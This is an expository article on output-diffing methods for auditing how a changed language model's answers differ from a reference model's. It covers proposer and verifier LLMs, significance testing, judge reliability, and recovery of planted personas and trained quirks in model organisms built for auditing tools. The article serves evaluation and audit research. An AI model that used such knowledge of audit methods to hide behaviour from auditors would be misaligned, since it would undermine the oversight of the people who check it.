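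The second drop could partly be chance, because the number of passing hypotheses for the edited model varied a lot between runs of the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 12. Still, the instruction lowered the count for both models at all three sample sizes tested. The hypotheses also shared slightly fewer words with one another. The score for this, which would be 1 if they had no words in common, rose from 0.874 to 0.898 for the first model and from 0.899 to 0.907 for the second. Two hypotheses can share few words and still mean the same thing, so this is weak evidence that the report covers a wider range of differences. Pope and colleagues think it is worth accepting fewer passing hypotheses for more variety in an audit, where finding the same difference thirty times is of little use.

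They also varied the number of answers that GPT-5 reads from each model, trying 10, 20 and 30. This made no consistent difference.

### What each way of reading misses

A proposer that reads one pair at a time cannot detect repetition across pairs. In the earlier example, version B named the dog Fido in 20 percent of its stories and version A did so in 2 percent. A single pair would usually show two dogs with different names, which is not unusual. A sample of 20 stories from each version would include about four Fidos from B and most likely none from A. Adding up the proposer's remarks on single pairs won't recover this difference if none of them mention the name.

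Pope and colleagues' proposer, GPT-5, can write only one hypothesis per group. If the answers in a group differ in three ways, it has to choose one difference or combine them, and it often combines them. For example, one hypothesis about the copy of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning covers narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step analysis, ethical limits and transparency. Pope and colleagues point out that their test rewards combining differences, because every additional clue helps the verifier guess which model wrote a text.

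They partly tested this idea by writing much shorter versions of six hypotheses about that copy by hand and testing them again. They measured AUC, the chance that the verifier gives a higher score to a text from the right model, where 0.5 is guessing. One hypothesis fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and another from 0.89 to 0.76. Two hardly changed or fell slightly, and two improved, with the larger gain from 0.73 to 0.79. So the extra clauses helped some of the long hypotheses and hurt others.

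Merging remarks from all topics can also hide a difference that reverses between topics, as in the earlier example where version B is briefer about programming and wordier about medicine. Gemini would call each version the longer one about equally often, so the 65 percent rule would discard its remarks about length. Pope and colleagues avoid this by grouping prompts by meaning, but that wouldn't help if the direction depended on something other than topic, such as whether the user writes politely.

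The limit on answer length also affects which differences the proposer can find. Kempf and colleagues let the models write up to 1,024 tokens. Pope and colleagues stopped them at 112 to save memory and money, so answers that would have run to 150 and 500 tokens would look equally long. The proposer would also miss any warning or bad advice that came after the cutoff.

Pope and colleagues merge hypotheses only after the held-out test, and they use scores instead of wording. They have the verifier score the same texts against every hypothesis that passed, then group the hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together. This puts differently worded versions of one claim in the same group, but it could also merge separate claims, such as "gives shorter answers" and "cites fewer sources", if the short answers are usually the ones without sources. The software then selects one hypothesis from each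 of three to eight groups for a person to read.

GPT-5 also reads all the hypotheses that passed and writes a summary of recurring themes. The summary is much easier to read than the hypotheses, but it isn't statistically tested. A theme could overstate what the hypotheses support, so a careful reader would have to check each theme against the hypotheses it cites.

### How many hypotheses, and at what price

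VibeCheck fixes the number of hypotheses, usually at ten per round and ten at the end. In the method of Pope and colleagues, the number of hypotheses equals the number of prompt groups, so the three collections produce 135 + 50 + 15 = 200 for each pair of models. With more groups, the proposer looks in more places, but more hypotheses must be tested against chance. Kempf and colleagues don't fix a number, and each surviving cluster becomes a hypothesis. The total seems to have been around 40, since they had a rival method based on sparse autoencoders produce 40 hypotheses to match.

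The number of hypotheses is a poor way to compare two methods or two pairs of models, because it depends on how many groups the prompts are divided into. Dividing the BOLD prompts into 100 groups instead of 50 would double the number of hypotheses without any change in the models.

Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per hypothesis on average: $0.077 for the copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, $0.101 for the copy with edited facts, and $0.093 for a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. These figures include the cost of the verifier and the summaries of themes, but not the cost of generating the answers. The team generated between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each pair of models and collection of prompts, using its own hardware.

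For the first copy on the Persona prompts, the verifier, a cheap open model called Qwen3-Next, used almost nine-tenths of the tokens but accounted for only about an eighth of the cost. GPT-5 wrote the hypothesis for about four cents. It produced some 3,300 tokens for a statement of at most 100 words, so most of that cost was presumably for reasoning that did not appear in the report.

At these prices, 200 hypotheses cost between $15 and $20. The cost of each hypothesis that passes the test depends on how much the models differ. About 146 of the 200 passed for the copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, or roughly 11 cents each. Only about 11 passed for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, or about $1.75 each. Small changes therefore cost more to find, though this is still cheap compared with paying people to read the answers.

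The other two designs also use most of their calls for checking. VibeCheck's verifiers judge one axis at a time, so checking ten axes on 839 pairs, with two verifiers and both orders of each pair, takes 33,560 calls. Kempf and colleagues' verifier judges up to ten hypotheses per call, so checking 40 hypotheses takes 4,000 calls for the original 1,000 pairs and at most 2,000 more for the held-out pairs, while extracting the differences takes 1,000. *So What's the Vibe?*, a Berkeley thesis that covers VibeCheck, presents features from sparse autoencoders as a cost-effective basis for this kind of comparison.

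### Which model does the proposing

The published results used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as proposers, all from 2024 or 2025. Each team used a different proposer, compared different models and used different prompts, so the results don't show whether one way of reading the outputs is better than another. Pope and colleagues repeated their experiments with three different verifiers, but GPT-5 wrote the hypotheses every time.

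The choice of proposer seems to matter. In the 2022 experiments, the larger version of GPT-3 described more of the datasets well than the smaller one did. Kempf and colleagues expect their method to improve as language models do. Their proposer also found a kind of difference that GPT-4o had missed two years earlier. It reported that the fine-tuned Qwen often makes up details, and that hypothesis identified the right model in 71.3 percent of the held-out pairs where it applied. But the newer proposer may have had an easier task, because a small model damaged by fine-tuning may make more obvious mistakes than GPT-3.5 did.

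## What testing on held-out answers establishes

Researchers test the proposer's hypotheses on held-out answers in two main ways. The verifier either sees both models' answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or sees a single answer and scores it.

### Pairs of answers and single answers

Kempf and colleagues use pairs of answers with the model names hidden and the order randomized, as in the support-desk example. Their verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns "1", "2" or "N/A" for each hypothesis, and its input doesn't show which model the hypothesis is supposed to describe. The software then records 1 if the verdict agrees with the hypothesis, −1 if it points to the other model, and 0 for "N/A".

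The order is randomised because language models used as judges often favour the first answer. Repeating the judgment doesn't remove this bias, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it can skew the majority verdict over many trials. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, describes an earlier set of test items that always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked perfect.

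VibeCheck and the 2022 system judge every pair in both orders instead, and count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes. If a verifier always picked the first answer, random ordering would make every hypothesis seem to apply to every pair and point to the right model half the time. Judging both orders would make every pair a tie, so no hypothesis would seem to apply.

Pope and colleagues' verifier reads a hypothesis, one prompt and a single answer, then rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches one model rather than the other. It scores equal numbers of answers from both models, between 80 and 400 per hypothesis depending on the experiment, with no indication of which model wrote each one. A scale from 0 to 10 gave nearly the same results.

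Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only whether a text has the property. They call a difference valid if the property is more common in the expected collection by more than one percentage point. Small samples can pass this test by chance. If two identical models each showed a property in 20 percent of their answers, a comparison of 500 answers from each would show a gap of more than one point in the expected direction about a third of the time.

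Testing on pairs of answers and testing on single answers can give very different results for the same difference. Suppose version A's answers to ten prompts are 100, 200, and so on up to 1,000 words long, and version B's answer to each prompt is 10 percent shorter. A verifier given both answers to a prompt will find B's shorter every time. But a verifier given one answer of 450 words can't tell whether it is a shortened answer to one question or a full answer to another. If one answer is picked at random from each version, B's is shorter only about 56 percent of the time. Pope and colleagues reduce this problem by including the prompt, which gives some idea of how long the answer should be. The single-answer test is harder to pass, but it is closer to the position of an ordinary user, who never sees the two versions side by side.

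Both tests depend on keeping the proposer's data separate from the verifier's. Dividing the data by prompt matters most for TruthfulQA, because Pope and colleagues generated between 20 and 100 answers to each of its questions. If the answers were divided at random, the proposer could read some answers to a question about eating watermelon seeds and write a hypothesis about seeds, and the verifier could confirm it on the other answers to that question. The hypothesis would pass but would predict nothing about the remaining questions.

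A strict significance threshold can't replace testing on held-out answers. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system kept a hypothesis only if its p-value was at most 0.001. But that p-value is valid only if the hypothesis was formed before anyone looked at the texts, and the system computed it on the same half of the data that the proposer had used.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues summarise the verdicts on pairs with two numbers. Write $J_i$ for the verdict on pair $i$ out of $n$ pairs. Frequency is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model:

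$$f = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad acc = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}$$

In the support-desk example, "gives shorter answers" has a frequency of 450/500 = 0.90 and an accuracy of 380/450 = 0.84.

Earlier work often reported a single number, the verified frequency difference (vfd). It is the share of pairs in which the hypothesis is right, which is $f \cdot acc$, minus the share in which it is wrong, which is $f \cdot (1 - acc)$:

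$$vfd = f \cdot acc - f \cdot (1 - acc) = f\,(2\,acc - 1)$$

For shorter answers this gives (380 − 70)/500 = 0.62. VibeCheck's separability is the same quantity, except that its sign shows which model ranks higher.

Kempf and colleagues object that a single number hides what kind of difference it measures. They compare a hypothesis that applies to 10 percent of pairs and is always right with one that applies to every pair and is right 55 percent of the time:

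$$0.1 \times (2 \times 1.0 - 1) = 0.1, \qquad 1.0 \times (2 \times 0.55 - 1) = 0.1$$

On 500 pairs, one hypothesis is right 50 times and never wrong, which could happen if a fine-tuned model sometimes encourages people to stop taking their medicine. A fair coin would almost never match that record. Another hypothesis is right 275 times and wrong 225 times, which could happen if one model has a slightly more formal tone. A fair coin does at least that well about 1.4 percent of the time. In a list of 40 worthless hypotheses, the chance that at least one would do so is over 40 percent, if the tests are independent.

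A perfect accuracy can also come from very few cases. The hypothesis that the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent, which is 17 pairs out of 500. If the true accuracy is $a$, the chance of 17 correct verdicts out of 17 is $a^{17}$, which falls to 5 percent when $a$ is about 0.84, so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the accuracy is about 84 percent. There is little doubt about the direction of the difference, since random guessing would get all 17 right only once in 131,072 tries. The frequency is also uncertain, and could plausibly be from about 2 to 5 percent.

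Frequency measures how often the verifier preferred one answer, not how many answers have some property. Only accuracy shows whether those preferences tracked which model wrote the answer. The verifier is instructed to answer "N/A" if the two answers fit a hypothesis equally well, so a habit that both models show equally in every answer could have a frequency of zero. But the verifier is also given four tie-breakers to try before answering "N/A", which pushes it to pick a winner. Two batches of answers from the same model might therefore get a high frequency for "uses clear formatting", with an accuracy near 50 percent.

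A simple text search can check the verifier on some properties. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", with a frequency of 11.4 percent and an accuracy of 96.5 percent. A search for table characters found tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's, a gap of 13.2 points. The verified frequency difference is 10.6 points, which is fairly close. But tables are about the easiest property to recognise, and a text search can't check the verifier's judgments about dangerous advice.

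### AUC and the role of chance

Pope and colleagues summarise scores from 0 to 100 as an AUC. Suppose a higher score means a better match with version B, and the verifier gives B's answers 80, 70 and 40 and A's answers 60, 30 and 20. If each of B's answers is paired with each of A's, B's answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

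The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability of getting an AUC at least this high by chance. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to B, all equally likely if the scores have nothing to do with the model. Only two give an AUC of 8/9 or higher, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. An AUC of 0.89 on six texts is therefore weak evidence. With several hundred texts, even a much lower AUC can be strong evidence. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the verifier's 80 means the same as another model's 80.

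Pope and colleagues run a one-sided test, which accepts a hypothesis only if its AUC is clearly above 0.5. This rejects hypotheses that have the models the wrong way round, but it also rejects some that describe real differences. Their proposer sometimes described each model's mistakes on TruthfulQA in a way that left the direction of the difference ambiguous. The verifier could then separate the two models but read the hypothesis backwards, which gave an AUC below 0.5, so the software discarded it.

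### Many hypotheses at once

Pope and colleagues test 200 hypotheses for each pair of models. If they accepted every p-value below 0.05, about ten would pass even if none were true. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank $i$ a limit of $(i/M) \times q$, where $q$ is the tolerated rate. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those above it. Here is an example with five hypotheses and $q = 0.05$:

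| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

Without any correction, the fourth hypothesis would pass too. The stricter Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/5 = 0.01 for each of the five hypotheses, and only the first would pass. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes more lenient as more hypotheses pass, because a few false ones matter less among many true ones.

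Pope and colleagues set $q$ at 0.05 and apply the procedure separately to each collection of prompts. For the Llama copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, an average of 108 of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed, so about five of those could be false. The procedure requires all the p-values at once, but the proposer's list of themes to avoid depends on verdicts made during the run. For these provisional verdicts, Pope and colleagues use a second method, SAFFRON, which starts with a fixed allowance for errors and uses some of it to test each new hypothesis.

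The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on answers from its own group of prompts, which keeps the tests fairly separate. Kempf and colleagues test every hypothesis on the same 500 pairs, so an unlucky sample of answers could affect the results for several hypotheses at once. They don't describe a significance test for individual hypotheses, and the confidence intervals in their main results are for the average over all hypotheses.

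In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to handle related tests. They study a similar task, in which a language model searches for patterns in the behaviour of one other model. Several existing methods for this task had false discovery rates (the share of reported patterns that are false) between 0.4 and 0.95.

Their remedy replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when a hypothesis is false, so a large one is evidence that it is true. One can think of it as the money that a gambler has left after starting with one dollar and betting on the hypothesis. They convert a p-value $p$ with the formula $E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester picks in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50, and one of 0.01 becomes 5.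 The procedure, eBH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. It accepts the top $k$ hypotheses for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k \cdot E^{[k]}}{K} \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the number of hypotheses and $\alpha$ is the tolerated false discovery rate. This holds however the tests are related. E-values from successive batches of answers can also be multiplied together, so a tester can look at the results so far and decide whether to collect more.

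Testing with eBH produces fewer findings. With ten hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.1$, a hypothesis needs an e-value of 100 to pass on its own. One with a p-value of 0.0001 would fail, although Benjamini–Hochberg would accept it easily. Three hypotheses with that p-value would all pass eBH. When Madras and colleagues added eBH to the existing methods, the false discovery rate fell to around the target of 0.1, but the methods made 36 percent fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Some of that loss probably comes from using half of the queries for testing.

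### Within a group and across groups

A hypothesis about answers to questions on agreeableness might hold only for those questions. Pope and colleagues therefore report two AUCs for each hypothesis that passes. The within-group AUC is measured on answers to new prompts from the group where the proposer found the difference, and determines whether the hypothesis passes. The cross-group AUC is measured on answers to prompts from the other groups in the same collection.

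A hypothesis's AUC within its own group of prompts can differ greatly from its AUC across groups. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, the Llama model with ten edited facts often described these people as political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. The hypothesis describing this pattern had an AUC of 0.877 within the group and 0.555 across groups, so it hardly helps to recognise the edited model on other prompts. By contrast, a hypothesis that the copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning analyses in steps and states explicit ethical limits had an AUC of 0.919 within its group and 0.952 across groups.

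Averaged over the hypotheses that passed, the cross-group AUC is only moderately lower than the within-group AUC. For the copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it was 0.686 on the Persona prompts, compared with 0.740 within groups. Pope and colleagues conclude that many of the differences hold beyond the prompts that revealed them.

Part of the remaining gap may come from selection. The within-group AUC decides which hypotheses pass, so those that pass include some whose AUC was high by chance, and that luck doesn't carry over to the other groups. Consistent with this, the gap for this copy, averaged over the three prompt collections, is about 0.056 among the hypotheses that passed but only 0.027 in a run that counted all the hypotheses, including the failures. The AUC of a weaker hypothesis also has less room to fall, which would shrink the gap too. Even so, the cross-group AUC is probably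 the better estimate of how strong a difference is.

### How far to trust the verifier

Pope and colleagues repeated their experiments with three verifiers: Qwen3-Next, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over the three prompt collections, which have 67 hypotheses each on average.

| Changed model | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-nano |
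|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three verifiers rank the changes by size in the same order, and they find similar numbers of differences when the change is large. For the edited model, though, about half the hypotheses that passed with Qwen would not have passed with either of the others. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the findings nearly disappear.

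The verifiers also disagree about which hypotheses are strongest. On the edited model and the Persona prompts, the overlap that Pope and colleagues report means that 14 of the 27 hypotheses in Qwen's top fifth are also in the top fifth of each of the other two verifiers. The verifiers' scores for individual texts correlate only moderately, mostly between 0.45 and 0.6 when the models being compared really differ.

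The likelier explanation is that Qwen is better at this task than the other two verifiers, not that half of its findings about the edited model are false. Its AUCs for that model were significantly higher than theirs on all three prompt collections. A verifier doesn't know which model wrote which answer, so random mistakes can't help it tell the models apart. They only make a real difference harder to detect, which means a weak verifier mainly causes testers to miss real differences. Suppose a verifier that sees pairs gives the wrong verdict at random one time in ten. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 80 percent would then score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent, and a worthless one would stay at 50 percent.

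A verifier's systematic mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones. If it confuses short answers with cautious ones, the description "is more cautious" will pass whenever the changed model writes shorter answers. Testing on held-out answers can't reveal this, because the verifier makes the same mistake on them.

Kempf and colleagues show that a verifier's judgments can be arbitrary when a property is subtle. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether answers assumed that the user is a woman, an assumption that one Gemma model had been fine-tuned to make. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini judged that one assumed a female user and that the other merely mentioned a cultural consideration. On the English prompts, it rated the reference model as making the assumption more often, while a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the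 fine-tuned model as doing so more often. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a tester with only one judge would have seen a difference in only one direction.

Other studies of language models as judges are mostly about rating quality, so they apply only indirectly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that, at a temperature of 1, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts about 86 percent of the time and with other judges 76 percent of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between repeated runs of the same judge. Newer and larger models did better but often still fell short of the usual standards.

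Agreement between runs doesn't show that the verdicts are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B gave the same rating all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, compared with 92.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but its ratings matched human ratings less well than Qwen's did. On mathematics, its ratings were almost unrelated to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.026. Running the same verifier several times would remove some noise, but a second verifier from another developer, or a person who reads a sample, is a better check on its mistakes.

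### Comparing a model with itself

The most direct test of the whole method would be to compare a model with itself. A tester would collect two sets of answers from the reference model, label one as the changed model's, and run every step from the proposer to the final list. Any hypothesis that passed would be false, because both sets came from the same model. Neither Pope and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues report such a test.

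When Pope and colleagues' method compares a model with itself, Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.05$ should accept no hypotheses in at least 19 out of 20 runs for each prompt collection, if every hypothesis is false. If several self-comparisons kept producing accepted hypotheses, something would be wrong with the procedure. At their price of about $0.09 per hypothesis, one run on the Persona prompts would cost around $12, plus the cost of generating the answers.

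The closest thing to a test for false positives is the comparison between a Llama model and the copy trained to forget Harry Potter. On the Persona prompts, none of the 135 hypotheses passed in any of three runs, even though the verifier scored 400 texts for each. The average AUC was 0.50. This is good evidence that the verifier doesn't find differences everywhere. But the two models do differ, so if any hypotheses had passed, nobody could have told whether they were false.

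Kempf and colleagues have more need to compare a model with itself as a control, because they apply no significance test and their direction rule lets small clusters through easily. This control would show what accuracies the method reports when there is no difference to find, and a tester could then ignore any hypothesis that scores no higher.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives that AI produces in science, adds that such a control has to go through the entire analysis, including the selection of results and the division of the data. Shuffling the model names just before counting the verifier's scores would take less computation, but it would miss some faults. For example, if the software accidentally tested hypotheses on the same answers that the proposer had read, shuffled names would still give an AUC near 0.5 and the error would go unnoticed. A full self-comparison would reveal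 it, because hypotheses that describe only chance differences in those answers would pass the test.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran a control of this kind for a related problem in *Measurement Under Selection*. They searched for properties of test questions, such as length, that go with a higher error rate in a language model. They then shuffled which answers counted as errors, so that every pattern was false, and repeated the search 50,000 times on each of three datasets. With Benjamini–Hochberg at a tolerated rate of 10 percent, between 4.6 and 6.6 percent of the searches selected at least one pattern. Also requiring the pattern to reappear in held-out data with a difference of at least ten percentage points reduced this to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent.

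Their own method, which sets its threshold by comparing real properties with shuffled copies, did worse on all three datasets. On the dataset where it did worst, it selected a false pattern in 23 percent of searches, and a held-out check reduced this to 8.5 percent. They could measure these error rates only because they had the control. They started from a fixed list of properties, whereas a language model that writes its hypotheses after reading the data has far more ways to fit them to chance patterns, so the error rates may not carry over to output diffing.

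### What "validated" means

Pope and colleagues call a hypothesis validated if it passes their test. They consider it true in the limited, practical sense that the proposer found it a plausible description of the answers it read, and the verifier could use it to tell which model wrote new answers, with a limit on the rate of false discoveries. They add that some clauses of a validated hypothesis may still not accurately explain why the models differ.

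Passing the test on held-out answers also doesn't mean the difference is large. The model trained to forget Harry Potter had about ten validated hypotheses on the BOLD prompts, with an average AUC of 0.588. Given one of these hypotheses, the verifier would on average rank a text from the right model above one from the other model about 59 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. With 400 scored texts, a difference this small can pass the test, although few users would notice it.

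One of those hypotheses, which covers prompts about musicians, shows that untested details can pass along with a real signal. According to the hypothesis, the original model writes about the video game Guitar Hero and Western musicians' careers, while the changed model writes about court cases, gossip and K-pop. It also includes a claim by the changed model that Lil Wayne's song "Lollipop" premiered on another rapper's MySpace page. The held-out prompts were different, so few if any of the test answers could have contained that claim. The hypothesis passed with an AUC of 0.572, presumably because of the broader contrast between careers and gossip. Its cross-group AUC was 0.519, hardly better than guessing.

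The test with pairs can't check the claims in a description separately either. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the rival method based on sparse autoencoders proposed that the fine-tuned Qwen "uses more anaphoric pronouns" (words like "it" and "they" that refer back to something) and promotes aggressive growth strategies. This description applied to 3.4 percent of the pairs and was right in 14 of those 17 pairs (82.4 percent). Pronouns occur in almost every answer, so the low frequency suggests that the verifier looked mainly for growth strategies. The result is almost no evidence about the pronouns, but the report would list both claims with the same figures.

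Testing each clause separately would help, but it would add hypotheses and so require a stricter correction for multiple tests. Even then, two clauses can both pass when only one describes what changed. If the new model simply writes less, its answers will also contain fewer sources and warnings, and all three statements will be true. To find out whether the model has become less careful, a tester would have to compare answers of similar length.

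A hypothesis that fails the test may still be true, because the verifier may have been too weak, the sample too small or the wording ambiguous. Validating a hypothesis shows only that the two models' answers to these prompts differ and that something in the statement helps to tell them apart. Before acting on a clause, such as one about dangerous advice, a developer should test that clause alone and read the answers the verifier based its verdict on. For the harmful-advice hypothesis about Qwen, that would mean reading 17 pairs.

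## Recovering differences planted on purpose

Tests on held-out answers check only the hypotheses that the proposer wrote. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model ten new habits, the proposer notices four of them, and all four pass. Precision, the share of reported differences that are real, is then 100 percent. But the report includes only four of the ten real differences, so its recall is 40 percent, and further testing of those four would never reveal the other six. Held-out tests help with precision, but calculating recall requires knowing how many real differences there are, and nobody knows that for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

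Researchers can plant a difference themselves, as Zhong and colleagues did for datasets with SynD5. They can then measure recall directly, but only for the planted behaviour. A model may pick up other habits during the same training, so a hypothesis that doesn't match the planted behaviour could still be true.

### Thirty-six personas

Pope and colleagues planted differences with instructions instead of training. Both models in each comparison were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but one received an extra passage before every prompt. The passage described a survey of people from different backgrounds and told the model to answer like someone who is, for example, "a believer in Hinduism". It also told the model to present the opinions as its own and not mention the survey.

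The team chose 36 of the 135 categories in the Persona collection because some categories rarely show up in open-ended answers. The 36 include wanting power or wealth, an interest in music or mathematics, political positions, religions, and traits such as narcissism. The team also used statements from these categories as prompts, with one group per category, and the verifier scored 80 held-out answers for each group's hypothesis.

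When a group's statements matched the planted persona, the method recovered the persona more than 99 percent of the time. But an auditor wouldn't know which questions to ask, so the main results count only the other 35 groups. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the held-out test, with an AUC of 0.94 within the group and 0.88 across groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each hypothesis that passed named the planted persona. The team ran the procedure four times for each persona, with fresh prompts each time. In every run, at least one of the 35 groups recovered the persona, and on average 65 percent did.

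In one run with the Hindu persona, a prompt unrelated to Hinduism asked whether the model would say that attraction to people of the same gender "is natural and OK". The reference model said yes, citing current science, and added that as an AI it has no personal opinions. The model with the persona brought up the Hindu scriptures, the Vedas and Puranas, and dharma, or righteous conduct. GPT-5 hypothesized that the reference model speaks as a neutral AI, cites science and human-rights norms and affirms gay rights, while the other model answers through a "Hindu-dharma lens". Gemini 2.5 Pro counted this hypothesis as a match.

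The part of this hypothesis about a neutral AI would probably have fitted any of the 36 personas, because the survey passage told the changed model to speak as a person with opinions whatever the persona. A hypothesis that one model talks like an AI and the other like a person with firm views could therefore pass in almost every group without naming the persona. Consistent with this, hypotheses that missed the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90 within the group and 0.82 across groups, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for those that named it. Pope and colleagues found that the misses typically described related but less specific traits. So roughly a third of the hypotheses described a real difference well enough to pass but did not identify the planted persona. A useful control would be to give the changed model the survey passage with no particular trait, which would show how much of the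 separation comes from the passage alone.

### Which personas were hard to find

How many groups recovered a persona depended mainly on which persona it was, which accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation in the results. Differences between the four runs accounted for 0.7 percent. In the table, recoverability is the share of the other 35 groups that recovered the persona when the team planted it. Elicitation is the share of planted personas that were revealed when statements from this category were used as prompts.

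| Persona | Recoverability | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Believes in Hinduism | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Wants a large following | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Politically conservative | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Supports gun rights | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Thinks abortion should be illegal | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Against immigration | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Against LGBTQ rights | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Six of the 36 personas had a recoverability below 0.5, and Pope and colleagues give two explanations. Gemini rarely expressed the personas opposed to immigration and LGBTQ rights, probably because it was reluctant to take such positions even when instructed to. There was often little difference to find, so better prompts wouldn't have helped much. Gemini did express support for gun rights, but only when the question was relevant, so a wider range of prompts would help.

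It seems hard to guess which prompts will be useful. Though both are about politics, statements against LGBTQ rights brought out 87 percent of the planted personas and statements from politically conservative people only 41 percent. This is a good reason to use many kinds of prompts instead of a few that seem relevant.

### How much the persona result shows

A persona counts as recovered in a run if just one of the 35 groups matches it, which is an easy standard to meet. If each group had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing a persona, at least one would do so in $1 - 0.9^{35}$ = 97.5 percent of runs. The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights counts as recovered in all four runs, but on average it appeared in only three or four of the 35 hypotheses per run. An auditor reading the list would have had no sign that those hypotheses were the important ones.

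The any-match rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 5 percent of hypotheses as matches, and its errors were independent, the rule would count 83 percent of runs as recoveries even if the method never found the persona. The average of 65 percent is more informative because occasional false matches would barely change it.

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge on 60 hypotheses, half of which it had called matches. It agreed with one of them on 83 percent and with the other on 77 percent, and they agreed with each other on 77 percent. The corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.67, 0.53 and 0.55. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people aren't very reliable at this task, perhaps because it is unclear how specific a hypothesis must be to count as a match. All three agreed on only 41 of the 60, so a different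 judge could plausibly change the 65 percent figure by several points.

The planted personas were also much easier to detect than the real changes Pope and colleagues studied. On Persona prompts, the average within-group AUC of the hypotheses that passed was 0.94 for the planted personas, 0.74 for the Llama copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.63 for the copy with ten edited facts. The team scored only 80 answers per hypothesis in the persona experiment, compared with 120 to 400 for the real changes. Good recall on the personas is therefore weak evidence of good recall on fainter differences.

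The prompts also suited the planted differences, because asking a model whether it agrees with a statement, usually about values or preferences, is a natural way to bring out a persona. The same prompts would be much less likely to reveal that a model had started writing careless code. Some of the 35 groups were also closely related to the planted persona. For example, when the team planted a desire for power, statements about wanting powerful positions still counted as a different group.

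### Behaviours trained into a model

An instruction that precedes every prompt can affect every answer, whereas training can confine a behaviour to certain topics. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models of about one billion parameters to show one of three quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the topic is food, or mentioning submarines when the topic is military. They also produced these quirks by instruction.

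On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their quirk in 0.14 percent of answers on average and never in more than 1 percent. The instructed models showed theirs in up to 12.5 percent, even after the team had refined the instructions. In 1,000 such answers, output diffing would have one or two examples of an average trained quirk, but 125 of the instructed quirk that appeared most often. Testing a method on instructed behaviours can therefore make its recall look much better than it would be on trained ones.

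The trained quirks were strong when the topic came up. One version of Gemma mentioned submarines in 77.5 percent of its answers to military prompts, compared with 15.2 percent before training. But when Szablewski and colleagues had a language model that didn't know the quirks read samples of the trained models' output and guess what they were, its guesses were almost always irrelevant, except for some of the submarine models. The team wanted this result because they were building test cases for tools that read a model's internal activity, and they didn't want the answers to reveal the quirk. Output diffing would use many more answers and a verifier, so this result doesn't measure how well it works, but it does show that a reader who hasn't seen the right prompts can miss a strong trained behaviour.

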